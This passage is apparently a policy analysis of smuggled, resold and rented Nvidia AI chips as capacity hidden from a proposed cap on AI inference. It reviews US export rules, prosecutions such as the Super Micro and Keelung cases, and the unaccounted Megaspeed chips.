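# Smuggled and gray-market AI chips as unregistered inference capacity

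## Which chips count as unregistered, and why this matters for limits on inference

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are the processors that train and run AI models. The best known are designed by the American company Nvidia and include the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the more powerful chips to China. Some still reach China through shell companies, intermediaries in other countries and a resale market inside China. No public body knows how many. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, gives a central estimate equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a wide margin in both directions.

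Unregistered capacity here means working chips whose location or user is unknown to the authority that enforces a limit on AI use. These chips matter because the authority can enforce the limit only on chips it can find. If governments capped the computing power that companies may use to run AI models, the authority would need a list of which chips exist, where they are and who uses them. A chip missing from the list could run day and night without counting toward anyone's cap.

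### Why inference could become the object of a limit

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters on a large body of data, usually over weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of code or the next step of a long task, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an expectation that inference will take up to two-thirds of all AI computing power in 2026. The causes it lists include AI agents, heavier computation per query and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

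That last use is the main reason for an inference cap, a proposed limit on the computing power used to run AI models, either in general or only for AI research. A trained model is a set of files that can be copied easily, but each copy needs chips for as long as it runs. Once a model can do useful research, its developer can turn chips into research labor. Twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies at once, or let the same number of copies make more attempts. If that labor speeds up the development of the next model, the supply of inference chips partly determines how fast AI advances, and a government that wanted to slow those advances could limit that physical supply.

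Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A large training run connects thousands of chips, and a facility of that size is hard to hide. Copies of a trained model can run separately, each on one server or a small group of servers, and can be in different buildings. Small lots of chips that would be of little use for training a leading model can therefore add up to a large inference capacity. Their owner also needs a useful model, but anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters.

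An enforcer could largely enforce a cap on all inference by locating chips and adding up their capacity. To enforce a cap on AI research alone, it would also have to know who is using each chip and for what, which can stay hidden even in a data center the enforcer knows about.

### Smuggled, resold, licensed and rented chips

Reports on Chinese access to American chips often mix four things that differ in law and in what the authorities can know.

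A smuggled chip has physically entered a country in violation of export controls. The key step is diversion, in which someone redirects chips sold to a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. The permitted buyer may be a pass-through company, a firm that buys in its own name for a hidden customer. Any U.S. record of the sale ends with that buyer, who is typically in a third country. Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips and servers that physically moved into China.

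The term "gray market" describes how a chip is sold, not how it entered the country. Epoch AI points out that reselling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so sellers can advertise more or less openly. Its median guess is that middlemen in this market handle 82 percent of smuggled chips. Adding a count of smuggled chips to a count of resold ones would therefore count many chips twice. The gray market can also include chips that were never smuggled, such as A100s that Chinese firms imported in 2021, before the controls existed.

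When chips are sold under license, by contrast, the seller must disclose them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Under BIS's January 2026 rule for H200-class chips, a license application must describe the security measures at the receiving facility and list remote users connected with China and several other countries. BIS therefore has a record of these chips at the time of sale, but that record can become outdated if the buyer later moves or resells them without telling anyone.

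Rented chips stay in a data center outside China, such as one in Malaysia, and a Chinese company uses them over the network. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that the export rules did not cover this service because a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by another law firm, also notes that Chinese companies had been able to rent such capacity abroad. The practice was generally legal until a new US rule took effect in November 2026.

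BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a license when a Chinese company was a data center's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". A separate requirement covers buying chips rather than renting them. According to Quartz (2026), a company headquartered in China has needed a license to buy controlled chips since November 2023, even for a site outside China, and BIS restated this in guidance in May 2026.

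| Kind of access | Where the chip is | Legal position | What BIS can know from its own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | China | Breach of US export controls | At most the first buyer, outside China |
| Resold on the gray market | China | Resale legal in China; entry may have breached US controls | Little or nothing about the present owner |
| Sold under license | China | Legal | Buyer, quantity and declared remote users at the time of sale |
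| Rented abroad | A third country | Generally legal until November 2026, with BIS disputing some cases | Perhaps the data center, seldom its customers |

For an American enforcer, then, smuggled chips and most resold chips are unregistered by both location and user. With rented chips, the main problem is that the user is unknown, while licensed chips start out on the register. A Chinese enforcer could order owners and data centers in its own territory to report what they have, though whether it would do so and share the answers is a political question. A smuggled server could therefore be unregistered under a cap that Washington enforced alone but registered under one that both governments enforced.

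A manufacturer can give every chip a serial number and record which server builder or distributor received it. That record proves that the chip exists and shows where it went first, but it doesn't show where the chip is two sales later, and it doesn't help a regulator who never receives it. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how far the number of chips a company receives can differ from the number later located. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Journalists reported the difference of about 50,000, but no court has tested that finding, and it does not by itself establish that the chips went to China.

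Proposals to close this gap predate the large smuggling cases. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, recommended that exporters report their sales of high-performance chips and that BIS keep a central, updated registry of owners outside the United States. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that companies notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership. CNAS attributed the uncertainty about the scale of smuggling partly to BIS's limited resources. Both proposals were meant to enforce export controls, but a cap on inference would need much the same list of owners.

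### Two units of computing power

A B200 does more than twice the work of an H100, so estimates of smuggling use H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than a count of chips. This unit expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. The comparison here uses dense 8-bit operations per second, meaning arithmetic on eight-bit numbers without skipping zeros to save time.

US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). To obtain it, one takes a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, doubles it (each such operation is a multiplication and an addition) and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers involved. With the rate in trillions per second, the H100 works out as follows:

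TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,832

An H100 thus has about 15,800 TPP. National Law Review gives about 36,000 for a B200, or 2.3 H100e. The rules also use the total TPP of a group of chips. The threshold in the November 2026 rule, 12 million TPP, is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 334 B200s.

The conversion is approximate. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed are B200s and counts the total as roughly 111,000 H100e. If the rest are equivalent to H100s, each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. A difference of a tenth in the conversion matters little compared with the uncertainty about the number of chips.

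Memory is a more serious omission for inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, and memory speed often determines how quickly a model produces text. A stock of H200s may therefore run models faster than its H100e figure suggests.

### The US export rules from 2022 to January 2026

Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on its model and the date it crossed the border, because the US government has changed its export controls several times.

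- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of chips that matched or exceeded the A100 in both computing performance and interconnect, the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnect and which it could still sell in China, as Grunewald and Aird describe.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical thresholds, and the A800 and H800 came under control too. The rule, in effect from November 17, 2023, also reached more countries and companies whose headquarters or parent was in China, wherever they operated. Applications to export to China faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia then developed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new limits.
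- April 2025: The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on the H20. By then, on Epoch AI's figures, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of them, about 220,000 H100e.
- July 2025: Washington lifted the H20 restriction. China subsequently restricted imports of the chip itself.
- December 2025: President Trump announced on December 8 that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports.
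- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on January 15. Applications for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory bandwidth moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

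The January rule opened a legal route for the H200 but kept the presumption of denial for the B200 and B300. An H200 that enters China without a license is still a smuggled chip, even if an identical one is imported legally. IFP estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Measured in H100e, that would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. But this is an upper limit on permitted exports and a poor guide to deliveries. Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China in early March 2026 while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and announced a restart later that month.

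### What share, and how fast

How much unregistered chips would weaken an inference cap depends first on what share of frontier-scale inference capacity they could supply. Frontier-scale inference capacity means the computing power that one leading developer uses to run its models, excluding what it uses for training. This measure suits the purpose of a cap because a hidden operation that could run half as many copies of a model as a leading developer would matter much more than one that could run only a hundredth as many.

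CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 30 percent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 6 percent. This share measures China's reliance on smuggling rather than the amount of smuggled capacity, and even a small share of a very large national total could rival a single developer's capacity. For scale, IFP equates two million H200s with the computing power of roughly one AI lab the size of OpenAI, including what the lab uses for training.

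A cap would itself increase the relative size of hidden capacity. If it halved a leading developer's permitted inference, the ratio of hidden capacity to permitted inference would double, even if no more chips crossed a border.

The other unknown is how quickly the stock of unregistered chips could grow. Chips already running in China when a cap began would escape it at once, but the enforcer would have time to find the buyers of chips that still had to be bought, moved and installed. A stock that took three years to build therefore needs a different kind of enforcement from one of the same size that could double in six months.

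## Documented smuggling cases and the routes they show

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described in court filings how particular lots of chips reached China, or nearly did. The filings give buyers, dates and sums, which makes them the most detailed public evidence on smuggling, but some are better established than others. A US criminal complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement. An indictment requires a grand jury to find probable cause, which is far short of proof. A guilty plea admits the offense, but not necessarily every figure the prosecutors have put forward. Alan Hao Hsu, his Texas company Hao Global and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun have pleaded guilty. Most of the rest is allegation, and defendants are presumed innocent until convicted.

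### The route in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They did not charge the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom the prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

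The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest official account of the route. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro in that company's name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives allegedly used encrypted messages to agree on the quantities and the destinations in China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license for such exports.

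Company-1 is a pass-through company, and the diversion happened at its warehouse. Each leg of the servers' journey to that warehouse would have looked lawful on paper. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared documents that falsely presented Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often confuse the two figures. Scannell, for example, reported for CNN that the three defendants were accused of diverting the full $2.5 billion. Prosecutors have not published a total for the diverted servers, but it is probably higher than $510 million, because they also allege that servers Company-1 claimed to be storing later in 2025 had already left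 for China.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and of helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

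Prosecutors say the defendants filled a rented warehouse with non-working copies of Super Micro's servers for an audit in August 2025. The Justice Department says the scheme involved "thousands" of these copies. Some were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the copies and attaching serial-number labels. An inspector who only compared labels with a sales list could have missed the substitution, and a chip register that relies on the same kind of check could be deceived in the same way.

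Judging by messages in the indictment, news of other arrests did not stop the participants. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and said he was "very concerned". Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests. Liaw replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis and, according to the authorities, continued working with Chang and Sun.

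On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts, which the Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the country, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the plea is part of an agreement with prosecutors and that neither side has disclosed whether Sun will cooperate. The court expects to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, with a trial date of November 2, 2026. Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or, by itself, confirm either of the two sums.

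The identity of the final customers is even less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that the Southeast Asian buyer was a company in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware, and the Justice Department named neither company in its announcement.

### Super Micro's reply

Super Micro has maintained from the start that it was a victim. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that on the day the court unsealed the indictment, the company pointed out that it was not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. It said the alleged conduct violated its policies. A week later, its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the individuals had deceived the company. Liaw resigned from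 the board.

Super Micro's independent directors then investigated with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. In August 2026 they announced that they had found no evidence that current senior management knew of the alleged scheme, as Gerut (2026) reported for Fortune. Because the finding covers only current management, it excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until the charges. The company also dismissed several employees after its internal inquiry.

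Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs announced on November 13, 2026, that it was investigating Super Micro, and criticized the company for limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### Buyers inside the United States

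Company-1 bought abroad, but in several other cases the first buyer was a small American company, so the seller thought it was making a domestic sale or a routine export.

The best-established of these cases is Hao Global, which the authorities pursued as Operation Gatekeeper. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, and KEDT (2025)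 reports that he called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI chip diversion case.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' local report *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That would mean about $110 million of the $160 million worth that Hsu ordered or tried to order did not get there.

Hao Global is also one of the few cases where both a price and a number of chips are public. Citing court documents, The Wire China reports that in January 2025 Hsu placed a $55.6 million order with the computer maker Lenovo for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips inside a server. They were to carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or eight chips per board, at about $23,000 per chip. At that price, the $50 million worth that prosecutors believe reached China would be around 2,200 chips. The Justice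 Department's announcement included no charges against Lenovo.

Mistaking baseboards for chips can throw off a count by a factor of eight. Covering Katy News reports that Commerce Department agents stopped "32 chips" in Atlanta on February 24, 2025. The Wire China reports that the first installment of the Lenovo order was 32 baseboards. If the agents stopped that installment, it contained 256 chips, at eight per baseboard.

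Operation Gatekeeper also led to charges against two men who allegedly used a different method. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, is accused of having workers in American warehouses replace the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The Justice Department says straw purchasers had bought the chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no license, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabeled goods and agreed to tell them not to mention China. An undercover agent watched the relabeling in New Jersey on May 12, 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment there the next day. Both men were in custody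 awaiting further proceedings in December 2025.

In this case, the smugglers began disguising the goods before they left the country. A false label and a false customs description can keep a chip out of the trade records altogether, whereas a false end user leaves a record that identifies the chip correctly but gives the wrong location.

In November 2025, U.S. prosecutors charged four people over an alleged conspiracy to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of them allegedly bought chips through a front company in Tampa, Florida, called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a real-estate deal, and a third allegedly supplied them through his electronics company in Alabama. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and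 January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. An A100 does a little under a third of an H100's 8-bit work, so the 400 chips that arrived amount to only about 125 H100e.

Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, an actual hardware dealer in the City of Industry near Los Angeles, was indicted on September 29, 2026, and arrested two days later. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, and an FBI official quoted there alleges that he sold them to the Chinese government. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling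 Scheme*, dates the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024. Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, where this hardware can be sent without a US license, and then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China.

The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one transaction in the indictment, including a purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million and a packing list for their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, the official was told where the servers had gone while the American export papers still gave Malaysia as the destination. Earthmade also received more than $176 million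 from two shipping companies in Malaysia during 2024, although freight companies don't usually pay the shipper. Prosecutors treat the money as proceeds of the scheme.

Two smaller sets of charges involve the same countries. A complaint described by The Daily Signal alleges that three people named Zheng, Kelly and English began conspiring in May 2023 to obtain servers for China in the name of Thai companies. They allegedly tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped to* describes a California case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who are accused of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Investigators who searched the office of ALX Solutions found messages on the pair's phones about shipping through Malaysia to get around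 US law, the department reports.

### Taiwan's case

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged a group of people over servers containing Nvidia B300s, which are more powerful than any chip in the American indictments. Reports differ on the number of defendants. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight in its headline, while *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports nine, including employees of both Nvidia and Super Micro.

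Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes the case, drawing on an account of the indictment in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 systems only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to resell them to prohibited customers. Flying Tiger Tech, a local server trader, obtained that approval and ordered 130 servers through a publicly listed distributor. Flying Tiger declared that it would install them in Taiwan for its own use.

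An order of that size triggered an inspection of the site. Flying Tiger allegedly presented a price quotation for data center space instead of a lease. Inspectors visited in September 2025 and found a working facility that lacked the racks, power and bandwidth to run 130 such servers, but nobody objected. A sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan is accused of telling headquarters that the inspection was complete, and a senior sales manager at Super Micro's subsidiary is accused of coaching the buyer through the review. A second Super Micro manager allegedly learned where the servers were going and took a share of the commissions.

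Super Micro approved the sale in three lots. Of the first 74 servers, 16 allegedly went directly to China in January 2026, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went to a Japanese company the defendants controlled and then through Hong Kong. The remaining 56 did not leave on their planned route. When the defendants declared them for export to Japan, they were asked for a permit for strategic high-tech goods, and they then submitted an application containing forged material.

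At eight chips per server, the 74 servers held 592 B300s. A B300 is close to a B200 in dense 8-bit arithmetic, so this is roughly 1,400 H100e. The reported profit on these shipments was $21.21 million, or about $287,000 per server, which is about the price of a complete H100 server in the Lui indictment.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Route | Quantity | Period | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
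| Super Micro | United States, Taiwan, pass-through company in Southeast Asia, China | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | 2024–2025 | Sun: guilty plea, October 2026. Liaw: not-guilty plea. Chang: fugitive |
| Hao Global | Texas shell company, Singapore and Malaysia, Hong Kong and mainland China | At least $160 million exported or attempted; about $50 million estimated to have arrived | October 2024–May 2025 | Hsu and company: guilty pleas, October 2025 |
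| Gong and Yuan | Straw purchasers, relabeling in US warehouses, China and Hong Kong | More than $30 million seized | Seizure in May 2025 | Charges, late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | Florida front company, Malaysia and Thailand, China | 400 A100s allegedly exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | September 2023–November 2025 | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Earthmade | California dealer, false end users in Malaysia and Singapore, China | More than $300 million allegedly exported | 2023–2024 | Indictment of Lui, September 2026 |
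| Zheng, Kelly and English | Thai companies as purchasers on paper, China | 750 servers for about $170 million, attempted order | From May 2023 | Criminal complaint |
| Geng and Yang | California, Malaysia, China | Tens of millions of dollars, allegedly exported | Not public in detail | Criminal complaint |
| Keelung | Taiwanese trader as declared end user; direct, or through Indonesia or Japan | 130 B300 servers approved; 74 allegedly sent to China; 56 stopped | September 2025–2026 | Indictment of eight or nine people, August 2026 |

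### What the routes have in common

In each of these schemes, the declared destination required no US license, whether it was a Southeast Asian country, Taiwan or the United States itself. BIS's licensing records would therefore contain nothing on these servers.

The chips were also mostly new, and the known suppliers were regular ones (Super Micro, Lenovo and an authorized distributor in Taiwan). A register compiled from manufacturers' sales would therefore have listed the servers in the Super Micro and Keelung cases, but at the wrong address. An enforcer relying on that register might count the servers' computing power toward the limit of a company that no longer had them.

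The payments also left evidence. Hao Global and the Janford defendants received wire transfers from China, and Earthmade's income came from two freight companies. In the Keelung case, Super Micro never examined the source of the buyer's funds because the sale went through a listed distributor, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with no business of its own has difficulty explaining where tens of millions of dollars came from, so sellers might have learned more by asking about the money than they did from inspecting warehouses.

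The inspections failed for different reasons. In the Keelung case, the visitors allegedly saw a site that could not have run the servers, and the sale went ahead because people inside the selling companies wanted it to. In the Super Micro case, the hardware on display was allegedly fake. Both cases involve staff who had commissions or sales targets at stake, so a regulator who relies on companies to report on their own customers would depend on people with a reason to ignore signs of smuggling. Yet Super Micro's compliance department had been suspicious enough to stop shipments, and the December 2025 inspection came only three months before the charges.

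### What these cases leave out

All of these schemes were discovered, and undiscovered ones may work differently. Several failed when someone physically checked the goods: an undercover agent in a warehouse, agents in Atlanta, officials asking for an export permit in Taiwan. Smugglers who avoid such checks would be missing from the table. American prosecutors also find it easiest to build a case when a buyer, a bank transfer or an assembly line is in the United States. A sale of Asian-built servers to an Asian buyer would leave less evidence within their reach. Taiwanese prosecutors brought the Keelung case, which is of this kind.

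Court cases also lag behind events. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, almost two years before his indictment. The Keelung prosecutors were faster, filing charges about seven months after the first shipments. A list drawn up in late 2026 therefore includes little of what smugglers moved that year, and activity appears concentrated in 2024 and 2025 partly because of when investigators finished their work.

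Hao Global, the New Jersey seizure, Earthmade and the Thai order total about $660 million, and a large part of that never reached China. Company-1 alone bought nearly four times as much. Counting prosecutions is therefore a bad way to estimate the scale of smuggling. A rise from eight cases to sixteen could mean very little, while one indictment involving a still-undiscovered buyer of Company-1's size could roughly double the total.

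These sums can be converted into computing power only roughly. Lui's 27 servers cost about $35,000 per chip if each held eight H100s, while Hao Global's baseboards cost $23,000 per chip without the rest of the server. At those prices, $510 million would buy between 14,500 and 22,000 H100s, and $2.5 billion between 71,000 and 108,000. The Super Micro indictment also covers B200s, which cost more but have over twice the computing power, so the total in H100e depends on the mix of models, which prosecutors have not published. The server count is also vague. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the announcement of the charges, but 14,500 chips would fill about 1,800 servers at eight chips each.

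The public accounts of these cases also do not show whether the chips were put into use. Most describe the route only as far as a port, a freight company or an unnamed customer in China. A prosecutor needs to show that a controlled chip left for China without a license, but does not need to show that anyone used it.

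## Chips bought in Southeast Asia that cannot be accounted for

Investigators can also look for smuggled chips by adding up the chips that a company or country has bought and subtracting those that someone can locate. The remainder can include shipments that no prosecutor has discovered, which court cases leave out. But it also includes any errors in either count, and it doesn't show who bought the missing chips or how they were moved. Public figures allow this calculation for one company, Megaspeed, and for the server trade between Malaysia and China.

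### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, buys AI hardware to rent out. It split off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and operates data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Thairath, a Thai news outlet that summarized a Bloomberg investigation, names Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main customers.

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg took the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, which valued the hardware at $4.6 billion or more. More than half of the imported chips were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

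The 50,000 missing chips are 37 percent of the imports. At the average import price of about $33,800 per chip, they are worth $1.7 billion, which matches the figure Epoch AI lists.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had earlier traced a smaller set of purchases, nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products bought by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. The newspaper found that the chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appear to serve customers in China remotely. If so, the chips are being rented out rather than smuggled, which is probably also true of most of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia located.

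The other 50,000 could have an innocent explanation. Chips often wait in a warehouse until a data center has the power and cooling to run them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Megaspeed imported more hardware than its declared data center capacity seemed to justify, which is consistent with either storage or diversion. Some chips may have been in transit, or may have arrived after Nvidia had catalogued the site they were meant for. The customs count could also be too high. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries could record an import, and adding their records together would count the server twice. Where customs records list servers or boards instead of chips, a wrong assumption about how many chips each one holds would also make the total wrong.

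The shortfall is so large that it is hard for any one of these explanations to account for all of it. A counting error could do so only if the import figure were 58 percent above the true number. Storing $1.7 billion worth of chips would be expensive, because Megaspeed earns its money by renting chips out, and idle hardware loses value as newer models appear. A delay of a few months is believable, but one of more than a year is much less so. In its model of smuggling, Epoch AI cautiously starts its range for what Megaspeed diverted at zero, whereas it assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China.

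Missing chips would be a problem for an authority enforcing an inference cap even if they were all sitting unused in a Malaysian warehouse, because their owner could install them later and the authority would not know where to look.

### What Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia know

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports. In response to Bloomberg's findings, Nvidia's spokesperson said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports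 far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*.

By then Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reports that Nvidia did this in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Imports appear to have continued afterward. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* carries a Reuters finding that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, and that one supplier was a unit of the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server builders, so its refusal to sell does not necessarily cut a customer off.

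Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) reports that BIS agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed on site in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Singapore and Malaysia have each said they know little. Singaporean authorities complained on November 12, 2026, that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. During a fraud investigation in March 2025, the minister K. Shanmugam said only that the servers in question "may contain Nvidia chips", according to Fortune's *Singapore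 probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Ghani, said on November 10, 2026, that Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any of the imported chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he had seen no indication of this.

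The customs check may not settle the matter, because Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and has required a permit to export American ones only since July 2025. A server imported in 2024 and exported the following spring would have needed no Malaysian permit for either step. Malaysian data centers also don't have to disclose their users, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Johari's government evidently did not have a full list of Nvidia's Malaysian buyers, since on November 30 he urged the company to reveal them and share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*.

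### Megaspeed's owners and the US blacklist

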